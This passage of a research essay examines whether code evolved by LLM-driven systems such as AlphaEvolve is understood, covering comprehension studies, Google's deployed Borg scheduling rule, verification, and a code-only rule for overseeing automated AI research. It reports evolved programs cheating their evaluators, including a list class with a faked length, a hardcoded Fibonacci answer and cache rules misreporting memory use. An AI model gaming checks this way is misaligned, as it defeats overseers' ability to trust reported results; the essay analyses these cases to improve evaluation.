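Some users did want to understand the programs. One let a run continue to see "whether simpler ones might emerge". Another couldn't tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". The theorem about Bruhat intervals also came from this study, but in that case the mathematicians had a single, fairly short winning program to read. Waiting for simpler programs may not work unless the user also asks for simplicity. DataDIVER's first stage rewarded accuracy alone and ended with long, repetitive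 code.

AlphaEvolve's developers ran the study. They had designed the interface to let users judge a run without reading code, so the users' habits partly reflect that design. The evidence is also qualitative. Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many participants read programs or for how long, and they didn't test whether anyone could say what a program did. They conclude that this way of working can turn computational search into "genuine mathematical understanding", but they base this on what the participants said and published.

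### Programs that exploit the evaluator

A rising score can also mean that a program has found a loophole in the evaluator. This happened often to AlphaEvolve's users. One reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. Bäuerle and colleagues don't print the code, but the trick could look like this:

```python
class Points(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000000
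```

Suppose the evaluator checks that each point is valid, then returns `len(points)` as the score. If a program puts three valid points into a `Points` list whose `len()` is a million, the points pass the check and the program scores a million. The evaluator can prevent this by counting the points itself as it checks them.

Any Python programmer who read these lines would see the trick, which is an advantage of code over a neural network's weights. But someone has to open the program first. A score of a million would make anyone suspicious, but a score just above the record would look like a discovery. Another user said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

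Bäuerle and colleagues don't say how the user with the redefined list noticed the problem. Most of the safeguards they describe don't involve reading evolved code. Users ran short tests before starting a long search, looked at pictures of the results, and added a second score, such as a count of broken rules. A language model also compared each experiment's setup with a list of known exploits. This check caught many problems in advance, but new exploits still commonly appeared during the search.

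Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". Some of the exploits they report took advantage of unreliable answers from cheap language models. Others arose because the evaluator checked a condition at only some points. For example, suppose a function must never be negative, but the evaluator tests it only at whole numbers. The function cos(2π*x*) would pass because it equals 1 at every whole number, even though it falls to −1 halfway between them.

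A reader who saw that formula in a program would spot the problem. In search mode, however, the function is more likely to be a long list of numbers adjusted by an ordinary optimiser, and nothing in the optimiser's code would look wrong. To find the error, a reader would have to plot the function at more points or read the evaluator. Readable evolved code helps most when the exploit is explicit in the code and somebody already suspects one. Neither team reports how many exploits people found by reading the programs.

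### Do complexity measures predict understanding?

DataDIVER used Halstead effort as a stand-in for how hard a program is to understand. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) tested whether measures of this kind predict how well people understand code. The study used 121 measures, including length, cyclomatic complexity, documentation quality and the reader's experience.

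The 63 participants included 38 undergraduates and 13 professional developers. Each tried to understand up to eight Java methods from a pool of 50, and could look things up online. The methods came from real software and were 30 to 70 lines long, not counting blank lines and comments. When participants clicked "I understood the method", the code disappeared from the screen and they answered three questions about the meaning of a name, the purpose of a call to another part of the same software, and the purpose of an external component.

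None of the measures predicted understanding well over the 444 attempts. Scalabrino and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The strongest correlation with correct answers was −0.16, for the coherence of the code's vocabulary. Ignoring ties, the two rankings disagreed on 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. More coherent vocabulary went with slightly worse answers, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

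Of the 73 measures left after duplicates were removed, 51 had no correlation as strong as 0.1 with any aspect of understanding. Combining measures helped a little, but the best model still misclassified a third of the attempts. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (2020) mentions a reanalysis of the data with other statistical methods, which found significant but small correlations.

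This is a good reason not to trust small differences in Halstead effort. Large differences may still be meaningful, since the Java methods were all of similar length, whereas DataDIVER reduced effort by a factor of ten. Real software also confuses readers with unfamiliar libraries, which are rarely a problem in a short priority function.

The participants' confidence is more worrying for claims about evolved programs. They said they had understood the method in about 69% of attempts, but in nearly three in ten of those (about 20% of all attempts) they then answered at most one of the three questions correctly. Some wrong answers may reflect poor memory, because the code was no longer visible. Even so, a researcher's statement that a program is easy to understand is weak evidence unless something else supports it. The mathematicians who studied Bruhat intervals had a proof, and DataDIVER's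 builders confirmed some predictions in the data, but their ratings of the programs' readability had no such check.

### Using language models as test readers

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as readers instead. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) did this in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, which studies programs that choose actions in a game or another task. They complain that researchers commonly print a few such programs and simply claim they are interpretable. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) makes much the same kind of claim about AlphaEvolve's models of how people and language models play a game, arguing that they are interpretable because each is a human-readable Python function based on known scientific concepts.

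Bashir and colleagues propose a score called LINT, which they compute in four steps:

1. A language model explains the program in plain language, without going line by line.
2. A second model checks that the explanation contains no programming jargon.
3. A third model writes a new program from the explanation, without seeing the original.
4. The score is how closely the new program's behaviour matches the original's.

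The researchers used GPT-4 for all three roles, generated five new programs from each explanation, and kept the best match.

They first tried ten ordinary C programs for tasks such as sorting, and ten deliberately unreadable programs for the same tasks, all winners of a contest for obfuscated code. All of the ordinary programs scored 1 and all of the obfuscated ones scored 0. They then tested 20 policies that a search had produced for the strategy game MicroRTS, and ten that people had written. To make these harder to read, they added lines that had no effect. The table shows how often the reconstructed program chose the same action as the original:

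| Policies | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced by a search | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Written by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

A different policy picked at random from the first group matched the original 73.3% of the time. So after the researchers had added 23 useless lines, an explanation was no more helpful on this measure than picking a policy at random. The two rows aren't comparable because the policies were in different programming languages.

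The experiment shows that clutter lowers the score, but no people took part. Bashir and colleagues say user studies should remain the gold standard, and they warn that a language model may know more about a subject than the people the program is meant for.

Another weakness of LINT matters more for evolved code. A high score shows that a program is readable, but not that anyone can predict its overall behaviour or explain why it works. For example, an explanation of the toy packing function could be "Find the space that would be left, multiply it by 6, divide by 11, and choose the bin with the smallest remainder." A model could easily rebuild the function from this plain-language explanation, so the function would get a perfect score. Yet the explanation doesn't mention that the function ranks even gaps ahead of odd ones.

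Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, also measure interpretability without testing people. They turn neural networks into small programs and estimate the programs' simulatability, which is how well a person could work out the action a policy takes in a given situation. They report that these estimates lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies, and that more interpretable policies sometimes perform better.

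Few studies have tested such programs with human readers. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), three people with programming experience, but none in the language used, edited imperfect machine-made programs to make them perform better on three tasks. Editing is a good test because it requires readers to use what they have understood, but three people are too few to establish much. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which presents scheduling policies as readable programs, leaves human studies to future work.

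### People reading code from language models

More studies have tested people on code that a language model wrote on request. This code should be easier to understand than most evolved programs, because it is usually short and the reader knows what it is supposed to do.

In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners showed that they understood the code in only 52 of 160 tasks. Half of the tasks contained faulty code, which made success less likely. But even when beginners understood what the code was meant to do, they failed to understand the code itself 58% of the time.

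*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone and produced another with the help of a language model. The experimenter then planted errors, such as a plus changed to a minus, in both methods and in a third that the participant had never seen. On average, participants finished searching for errors 20% faster in their own code than in the generated code, and found 11% more of them. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

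People apparently learn about a program partly by making decisions about it. Nobody has made those decisions for an evolved program, although whoever wrote the skeleton knows why that part looks the way it does. This may be one reason the FunSearch researchers learned more from their programs than a newcomer would.

### Does an AI-written summary count?

If a program is thousands of lines long, people will often read a summary instead. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, show why this is risky. They gave 86 Python programmers short functions with machine-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. For example, one function returned the values that two lists have in common. An incorrect assertion about it looked plausible but failed if a shared value appeared twice in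 the first list.

The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately, but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases (roughly 4 out of 5). Adding a plain-language explanation of the assertion did not help overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgements than accurate ones did, and made people more confident than they were with no explanation (4.25 compared with 3.99).

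Most of these assertions and explanations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But fewer mistakes wouldn't make people better at noticing the ones that remain, and might lead them to check less often.

A person who has read only an unchecked summary of a program may well have a true belief about it, but doesn't understand it, because they would feel just as sure if the summary were wrong. People can understand a program without reading its code if someone has tested the summary against the program. For example, someone who learns from a reliable source that the best OR heuristic never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units can predict its placements without seeing the code.

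The mathematicians in the AlphaEvolve study used summaries mainly to decide where to look, so a bad summary might make them overlook a good program. A wrong summary does more harm if someone publishes it as the reason a program works.

A summary of a program can be tested in several ways. Georgiev and colleagues compared Deep Think's formulas for the size of Kakeya sets with the sizes the programs produced. Herrmann and Pallez compared their description of c14 with its placements and found that the two often differed. *Scheduling That Speaks* suggests rejecting an explanation if it mentions concepts that aren't in the program, or says a factor raises a score when it lowers it. This would catch made-up details, though it would miss a convincing but mistaken account of why a rule works.

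The LINT procedure also tests a summary, since a model can rebuild the program only if the summary contains enough information. But the result depends on the situations the researchers try. In one MicroRTS example, the original policy trains workers before spending resources on anything else. The summary left out this priority, and so did the rebuilt program. The two programs still behaved identically by the researchers' measures, because at the start of those games the player can't do anything else with its resources. If players started with more resources, the two programs might behave differently.

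### The missing experiment

A direct test would give one group of people an evolved program and another group only examples of its inputs and outputs, then ask both groups to predict the program's outputs for new inputs. No one seems to have published such an experiment on programs evolved with a language model.

The closest results concern logic programs, which are made of short logical rules. In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed that the strongest kind of machine learning should teach people something that measurably improves their performance. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Stephen Muggleton and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2018. Their participants could not reliably work out a relational concept (one that, like "grandparent", depends on how people or things are connected) from examples. But when they saw the definition the system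 had learned, they could apply it to new cases.

Later results were mixed. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai and Langer, 2022) describes an earlier study in which machine-learned explanations sometimes helped people learn a game and sometimes made them worse at it. In the paper's own experiments, people understood more when they learned simple concepts before complex ones. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that explanations written by language models are not yet enough to teach people an active learning strategy, a method for choosing what to ask next.

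Researchers have also run studies similar to the examples-only half of the experiment. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), people saw examples of an agent's choices and predicted its choices in other situations. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), 25 people watched the first 20 steps of another person's behaviour and predicted the next five actions. The researchers used the same set-up to test how well people predict an agent that follows a fixed script.

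Which group does better could depend on the choice of new inputs. With the toy packing function and bins of 10 units, someone who sees a few dozen placements might notice that the function prefers even gaps while someone with the code is still working out remainders. But with bins of 20 units, a gap of 13 scores −1 and a gap of 12 scores −6, so the function prefers the odd gap. Someone relying on the earlier pattern would predict the wrong bin, but someone with the code could still calculate the right one.

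The experiment should also have participants predict how a program will perform over thousands of items and on which kinds of items it will do badly, because a patient reader can work out any single placement by hand. c12 and c14 would make a good pair, because a careful reader should be able to tell from c12's code when it will lose its advantage, while c14's code gives little indication of this. A third group could read only a description in words of Herrmann and Pallez's two-threshold rule. If that group made the best predictions, the useful part would be the explanation people wrote after studying the code.

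## Evolved code in production: interpretability as a reason to deploy

Google runs evolved code in systems it depends on and cites interpretability as one reason. The best-documented case is a rule for Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues print the whole rule in the AlphaEvolve white paper, so outsiders can read it and judge how much they learn from it.

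### The Borg scheduling rule

A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its processors are idle. Engineers call those idle processors *stranded*. Assigning jobs to machines so as to avoid this is a form of bin packing in which every job has two sizes, CPU and memory.

The rule takes four numbers, which are the CPU and memory that a job needs and the CPU and memory that a machine has free. With shorter variable names, it looks like this:

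```python
def score(required, free):
    cpu = required.cpu / free.cpu
    mem = required.mem / free.mem
    return -(cpu + mem + mem / cpu + cpu / mem)
```

The first two lines compute the share of the machine's free CPU and the share of its free memory that the job would use. The last two terms penalise a mismatch between these shares. If *x* is one share divided by the other, the two terms add up to *x* + 1/*x*, which equals 2 + (*x* − 1)²/*x* and is therefore smallest when the shares are equal. A job that takes equal shares leaves the ratio of free CPU to free memory unchanged, so the machine tends to run out of both at about the same time. The other two terms favour machines with a lot of free CPU and memory.

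Here are the scores of five machines for a job that needs 4 CPUs and 8 GB of memory:

| Free before | Share of CPU and memory used | Free after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 CPUs, 80 GB | 10%, 10% | 36 CPUs, 72 GB | −2.20 |
| 8 CPUs, 16 GB | 50%, 50% | 4 CPUs, 8 GB | −3.00 |
| 6 CPUs, 8 GB | 67%, 100% | 2 CPUs, no memory | −3.83 |
| 4 CPUs, 8 GB | 100%, 100% | nothing | −4.00 |
| 40 CPUs, 16 GB | 10%, 50% | 36 CPUs, 8 GB | −5.80 |

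The third and fourth rows are surprising because the rule ranks a placement that strands two CPUs above one that fills a machine exactly. This may rarely matter, since a large data centre usually has roomier machines available and Borg also weighs other objectives. But the white paper doesn't discuss this ranking, and someone who knew only that the rule reduces stranding would wrongly expect it to choose the exact fit.

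The original variable names, `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`, could also mislead a reader. They suggest the share left over, but the code calculates the share used. Anyone who trusted the names would conclude that the rule packs machines as tightly as possible, when it favours empty ones.

AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Borg was already using. The evaluator was a simulator that replayed historical snapshots of jobs and machines from across Google's data centres. The engineers then tested the winning rule on recent data that the search had not used. It beat the old rule, so they deployed it everywhere. Measurements after deployment were consistent with the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. When Novikov and colleagues announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, the rule had been in production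 for over a year.

The white paper says Google chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to place the jobs. It says the code performed better and had advantages in "interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment", but gives no figures for the alternative. Since the code also performed better, the decision doesn't show how much performance Google would have been willing to give up for readability.

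### Is the rule clear because it is code or because it is small?

The white paper shows a coloured plot of the rule next to the code. Only the CPU and memory shares affect the score, so a square plot with one share on each axis covers the whole function. In steps of 1%, the plot needs 10,000 values. A neural network with the same two inputs could be plotted the same way, and an engineer could look up its score for any machine just as easily.

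The number of inputs matters much more than the format here. With three inputs, the same steps give a million values, which someone could still view as a series of 100 plots. With 38 inputs, taking only two values for each gives about 275 billion combinations. A program that used all 38 in a complicated way would be nearly as hard to survey as a network.

The code does help explain why the plot is complete. The rule receives four numbers, and trying 100 values of each would give 100 million combinations, but a reader can see at once from the code that the four numbers reduce to two shares. The algebra about equal shares also holds for every possible value, including those between the plotted points.

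### What the four advantages require

Novikov and colleagues list the four advantages together, but they demand very different amounts of understanding.

Interpretability could mean any of the three levels of understanding. The Borg rule is readable, and a reader can predict which of two machines it will rank higher. It is only partly explained. Equal shares make sense as a way to avoid stranding, but the white paper gives no reason for favouring empty machines or for weighting all four terms equally.

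**Debuggability** means that engineers can trace a bad decision to its cause by repeating the decision and inspecting the intermediate values. If a job strands two CPUs, they can print the four terms and see that the reward for extra room outweighed the penalty for unequal shares. They can also see that the formula would divide by zero if a job requested no memory. They can do all this without knowing why the rule works well overall. Engineers can print a neural network's intermediate values too, but those values usually have no obvious meaning.

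**Predictability** can mean that the same input always gives the same output within a known time. The Borg rule is predictable in this sense because it contains no loops or random numbers, but a trained network with fixed weights can be too. Readable code may not be. *VRPAgent* (2025), which evolves heuristics for planning delivery routes, describes winning programs that draw random numbers to choose a method at each step. Predictability can also mean that people can foresee the overall result, but Google needed a simulator for that.

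**Ease of deployment** depends mostly on the program's language and size. Engineers can add a few lines to an existing system, test them, and restore the old version if something goes wrong. *Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why neural networks are hard to use in the core of a computer system, only the first of which concerns understanding: their behaviour is opaque, training and running them requires extra infrastructure, and connecting them to existing code is awkward.

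FunSearch's bin-packing heuristic c14 would do well on the last three, at least in their weaker senses, although experts couldn't tell from its code how it packs items. An operator can therefore have good reasons to want code even if nobody can explain it.

The Borg rule can't cause an invalid placement either, because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable for the job. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction". The same would be true if a neural network or a random number generator ranked those machines instead.

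All of this comes from Google, which has an interest in promoting AlphaEvolve. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often engineers had to debug or withdraw the rule, or compared its incidents and debugging time with those of an opaque scheduler. The 0.7% is evidence that the rule works, but it doesn't show whether being readable made the rule safer or cheaper to run.

### How Google checked its other evolved code

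The white paper describes three further cases in which engineers had to decide whether to accept an evolved change:

| Case | What AlphaEvolve changed | How Google knew it was correct | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | the sizes of the blocks | the calculation itself stayed the same | 23% faster |
| Chip circuit | a description of the circuit in Verilog | verification methods and chip designers | fewer bits |
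| Attention | code generated by a compiler | random tests, then human experts | 32% faster |

Training Google's Gemini models involves multiplying large matrices. A chip does this by splitting them into blocks called tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the hardware. AlphaEvolve evolved a heuristic for choosing the tile size. The engineers used half of a collection of real matrix shapes for the search and kept the other half for testing. The heuristic reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. Apart from rounding, every valid tile size gives the same product, so the engineers mainly had to measure speed, and Google could have accepted the heuristic without anyone understanding its choices.

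Reading the code mattered more for the circuit. AlphaEvolve's edit, written in Verilog, a standard language for describing chips, removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Suppose a circuit adds two numbers from 0 to 15 and reserves six bits for the sum. The sum is at most 30, which fits in five bits, so the sixth is unnecessary. A chip designer can see this from the code, and a computer can confirm it by trying all 256 pairs of numbers. Two 32-bit numbers have about 18 billion billion possible pairs, which is too many to try, so confirming the edit takes a general argument or a tool that can prove the original and edited circuits equivalent.

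Novikov and colleagues say that using Verilog fosters trust and makes changes easier to adopt. Being able to read the code was therefore useful, but this saving could have been made without anyone reading it. They report that the software that turns Verilog into a physical design found the same improvement independently.

The attention code was the least readable. Attention is the central calculation in most language models, and AlphaEvolve edited a version that a compiler had generated for debugging, not for people to change. During the search, the evaluator compared every edited version with the original on random inputs. Such tests can miss rare errors. A program that is wrong for one input in a million will pass 1,000 random tests 99.9% of the time. Human experts therefore confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. They had to show that it did the same job as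 the original, but they didn't need a general theory of why it ran faster.

In an update from May 2026, Novikov and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, on a later circuit that was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. Engineers may have understood the circuit later, but its strangeness evidently didn't stop them from using it. Novikov and colleagues also report new rules for managing caches, and others for reorganising stored data in Google's Spanner database that cut unnecessary writes to storage by 20%. They don't say how engineers checked any of these changes or whether the engineers could explain them.

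### Evolved code against a neural network already in use

Google does run opaque models in production when other safeguards are in place. One such model, a neural network, decides when a compiler should *inline* a function, which means replacing a call to the function with a copy of its code. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to evolve C++ code for the same decision and compared it with the network.

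Inlining usually makes a program larger, but not always. Suppose a function has 20 instructions and each call to it takes three. If the program calls it five times, inlining every call replaces 35 instructions with 100. If the program calls it only once, inlining replaces 23 instructions with 20, because the separate copy is no longer needed.

The evolved rule shrank more than ten of Google's programs by an average of 8.79%, and the network shrank them by 8.52%. The network was about two years old and the researchers had not retrained it, so the difference doesn't show that code is better than a network. The compiler checks that inlining is legal before it runs either one, so a bad decision can make a program larger or slower but not incorrect.

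The compiler's handwritten rule tries to save space by inlining less. Chen and colleagues learned from reading the evolved rule that it eagerly inlines functions with only one caller and favours functions whose code the compiler can largely delete after inlining. They could therefore explain the rule's success with reasons that would make sense in another compiler, which goes further than what Google has published about Borg.

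The evolved rule has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 in the handwritten one. Chen and colleagues warn that short code isn't necessarily easier to maintain, and that a rule that also had to account for speed might be longer. In an earlier talk, also called *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025) mostly list practical advantages of evolved code over a neural network. For example, nobody has to train a new model, and engineers can add the code to the compiler just as they would add handwritten code.

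### What users outside Google report

Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026. *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) says AlphaEvolve returns "human-readable, optimized code". However, Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* says the service isn't intended for cleaning up code or improving its style.

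The programs can also be much larger than the Borg rule, which is seven lines long in the white paper. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends keeping the whole program under 4,000 to 5,000 lines, in up to 50 files. Even if AlphaEvolve changes only part of a program, a reader may need to know the rest to understand the change.

Customers' statements differ on how important understanding is. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), an executive at the quantum computing company qBraid says AlphaEvolve returned "something we could read, verify, and understand". In the same announcement, the payments company Klarna praises "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". The announcement contains no independent benchmarks, as InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with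 Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) points out.

JetBrains, a customer that makes programming tools, describes its results more cautiously than Google does. In Google's summary, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius say that JetBrains improved its software's performance by more than 15–20%. JetBrains' *How We Use AlphaEvolve to Make Complex IDE Algorithms Faster* (2026) reports that gain on an artificial benchmark for one component, the data structure behind its search index. The engineers tried five evolved candidates in the full product, and only two gave a statistically significant improvement. The best reduced indexing time from 17.4 to 16.6 seconds, or about 4.6%.

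JetBrains describes the candidates as mostly variants of a familiar data structure with improvements for special cases, so its engineers evidently understood the general design. They still needed the full test to find out which candidates helped. The company's director of engineering says that engineers keep control of "the benchmark, review, and release decision". JetBrains worked on the project with Google staff, so its account isn't fully independent either.

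The monitoring company Datadog built its own system similar to AlphaEvolve. Miretskiy, Nalla and colleagues report in *From hand-tuned Go to self-optimizing code* that it evolved a valid, faster version of a function that merges lists of labels. The engineers decided not to use it because they didn't trust the benchmark. To improve the benchmark, they recorded what the function's inputs looked like in production, which they could not have learned from reading the code.

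In another test at Datadog, the evaluator measured only how fast a program calculated the 42nd Fibonacci number. The winning program returned the stored answer, 267914296, when asked for that number. This shortcut is obvious to anyone who opens the program, as is the list with a false length that an AlphaEvolve user reported.

### Verification in place of understanding

Dwivedula and colleagues argue that checks on evolved programs have to be automatic, because a company that evolves thousands of them can't have its engineers study them all. They also show why ordinary tests aren't enough. They used a language model to evolve rules for what to remove from a cache, a store of data kept in fast memory, when it runs out of space. Several rules, including the best one, reported using 16 bytes of bookkeeping data per object when they used up to 40. The simulator used the reported number, so it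 let these rules store more objects than the cache could hold, which raised their scores. The researchers had to correct the programs by hand.

They also had a coding agent write ten cache rules. One contained a bug that could release the same memory twice, which can crash a program. The tests never triggered it.

Their solution is a restricted programming language called Anvil, which has no pointers, recursion or unlimited loops and doesn't let programs allocate memory. Every valid Anvil program is therefore certain to finish and can't misuse memory, whether or not anyone has read it. Developers write the separate code that keeps the statistics and carries out the decisions. Anvil's guarantees don't cover how well a rule performs, so an evaluator still has to measure that.

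Automatic checks can be wrong. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes an audit of 174 evolved heuristics for an industrial control task. The verification tool's proofs of a safety property were invalid for 63 of them, including the best heuristic, because the tool kept using old values when it reached code it couldn't translate into logic. Another fault made 22 heuristics appear to break rules. The researchers repaired the tool and ran the audit again.

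People who rely on verification therefore still need to understand the properties they are checking and the tool that checks them. This can be much less work than understanding every program, because the same tool can check thousands of them. But verification only rules out the failures that someone thought to specify, so a verified scheduling rule could still strand CPUs on every machine it fills if no one specified that as a failure.

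## Keeping automated AI research in readable code

When Google deployed evolved code, engineers could test it on a job they already understood, such as assigning work to machines. AI systems now also do AI research, which may produce new ways to build or train other AI systems. One way to keep people informed would be to accept such results only as code.

### The proposed rule

Under this rule, an AI system that does AI research could hand over the following only as source code that people can inspect:

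- architectures, which are layouts for the calculations inside a neural network
- loss functions, which turn a network's mistakes into a number for training to reduce
- optimisers, which are rules for changing the network's weights
- training procedures, which combine all of these with data

It could not hand over learned components or raw weights. For example, the rule would allow the optimiser `w = w - rate * gradient`, but not a small neural network that takes the gradient as input and returns the change in `w`.

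This wording of the code-only rule is a reconstruction that extends the claims about readable code from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve to AI research. It resembles a proposal in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), in which auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research. They would need a deep understanding of its design, its code and the process behind it, and good familiarity with the results, but would not have to explain a trained model's internals or the root causes of its behaviour. The proposal also separates code from weights, but it tests what people understand, whereas the code-only rule restricts the format.

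The rule needs clarifying before anyone can apply it. A Python file can contain a list of a million learned numbers, so the rule has to treat such a list as weights. Many standard training methods also use a second network, such as a reward model, which scores a language model's answers. A literal ban on learned components would rule out these methods. A more practical version would let the code use any network that the lab already has or can train by running the submitted code. The lab could then repeat the process that produced every weight, even if nobody could say what the weights do.

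Code is easier to work with than a neural network's weights because researchers can compare two versions line by line, test each part separately, delete a part to see what changes, and reuse the parts that work. They can delete weights too, but a single weight rarely has a purpose anyone can name.

### Learning algorithms for games

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve algorithms that learn to play games with hidden information, such as poker. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* shows how useful it can be to delete parts of these algorithms.

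One of these algorithms, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), plays against itself for many rounds. At each decision, it keeps a running total of how much better it would have done by choosing each action. This total is the action's regret. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If three actions have regrets of 30, 10 and −20, it plays them 75%, 25% and 0% of the time. Its final strategy is an average of its strategies from all rounds.

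AlphaEvolve rewrote the Python code for adding up regrets, turning them into a strategy and averaging the strategies. The evaluator used four small games and measured exploitability, which is how much players could gain on average by switching to their best reply. The winning program, VAD-CFR, had lower exploitability than every human-designed algorithm in the comparison on 15 of 18 games, including games it had not evolved on.

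The program was complicated, so Li and colleagues removed one part at a time. The table converts their logarithmic scores into multiples of VAD-CFR's own exploitability, where a higher number means a worse result:

| Part removed | Training games | Other games |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking how much regrets fluctuate | 7 | 1.07 |
| Boosting new regrets | 9 | 1.6 |
| Predicting the next regrets | 11 million | 8 |
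| Forgetting negative regrets faster than positive ones | 16,000 | 12 |
| Leaving the first 500 rounds out of the average | 180,000 | 100 |

The first two parts helped mostly on the training games, which AlphaEvolve had used for scoring. The volatility part, which gives VAD-CFR its V, matters least on other games. Li and colleagues then wrote a simpler algorithm, WOP-CFR, around the last three parts. Its exploitability was about six times as high as VAD-CFR's on the training games but 24% lower on the others.

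The researchers could partly explain the result. For example, they argue that leaving out the early rounds gives a better average because those rounds are noisy. But deleting a part of the algorithm shows only that the part matters, not why, and they have no proof that the algorithm always approaches a good strategy. The results also come from a single AlphaEvolve run, and people had to decide what to keep.

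Outsiders can check the explanation against the formula. In WOP-CFR, round *t* multiplies the old negative regrets by

```
t^(−0.1) / (t^(−0.1) + 1)
```

Li and colleagues write that the multiplier for the same feature in VAD-CFR "rapidly decays toward zero". In WOP-CFR, the multiplier falls only from 0.5 in the first round to about 0.33 in round 1,000. Old negative regrets still disappear quickly because each round multiplies them by at most 0.5, which shrinks them to less than a thousandth of their original size within ten rounds.

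The number 500 is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues measured the CFR algorithms after 1,000 rounds, so "skip 500 rounds" and "skip the first half" give the same result. The Bruhat programs had a similar ambiguity between a constant and a formula. The distinction matters here because WOP-CFR, as written, would have no average to return after 400 rounds.

They also evolved a method that builds a collection of strategies for each player. This time they replaced the core of the evolved program with a simpler calculation, related to one already known in game theory, and exploitability on new games fell by about 13%. The algorithm they recommended was based on the evolved code but was partly their own work.

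### Other algorithms and architectures

Two other systems evolve learning or game-playing algorithms as code. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) reports competitive results from evolved update rules, without requiring the structures such rules usually have. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to write general search procedures and knowledge about particular games as separate modules, and argues that combining both in a single program fails. Separate modules also let readers see which parts should carry over to a new game.

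In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an automated research system, ASI-ARCH, to design neural network architectures. It ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention. They claim 105 state-of-the-art architectures, the best of which improved on the existing DeltaNet design by nearly three times as much as Mamba2, another existing design, did. Their abstract describes an analysis of which parts of ASI-ARCH made it successful, but that is a different question from why the architectures work. Li and colleagues analyzed two algorithms, and doing the same for 105 architectures would be a large research project.

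None of this work shows how much performance a lab would lose under a code-only policy. Li and colleagues did not compare their algorithms with neural ones, though they cite several systems in which a neural network serves as the update rule, including the one in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). A lab that followed the policy strictly could not accept such an update rule from its AI systems. If neural update rules turn out to be much better, the lab will have a strong incentive to make an exception.

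### A readable procedure can train an unreadable network

Even if the rule cost nothing, it would cover only the recipe for a network. This training procedure is about twenty lines long:

```python
import torch
from torch import nn

def train(pictures, labels, steps=10_000, rate=0.1):
    network = nn.Sequential(
        nn.Flatten(),
        nn.Linear(3 * 32 * 32, 500),
        nn.ReLU(),
        nn.Linear(500, 2),
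    )
    loss_function = nn.CrossEntropyLoss()
    for step in range(steps):
        batch = torch.randint(len(pictures), (64,))
        loss = loss_function(network(pictures[batch]), labels[batch])
        network.zero_grad()
        loss.backward()
        with torch.no_grad():
            for w in network.parameters():
                w -= rate * w.grad
    return network
```

A machine learning engineer can explain every line of the program, which trains a network with 1,537,502 weights to sort small colour pictures into two groups. Each step picks 64 pictures at random, calculates the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that should reduce it.

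Suppose a network is trained only on pictures of red circles, labelled 0, and blue squares, labelled 1. It will probably sort new red circles and blue squares correctly, but the training pictures don't settle how it will label a blue circle. Colour and shape both fit those pictures perfectly, so the network may rely on either one or on a mixture of the two. An experienced engineer might guess colour, but would have to test the network on some blue circles to be sure.

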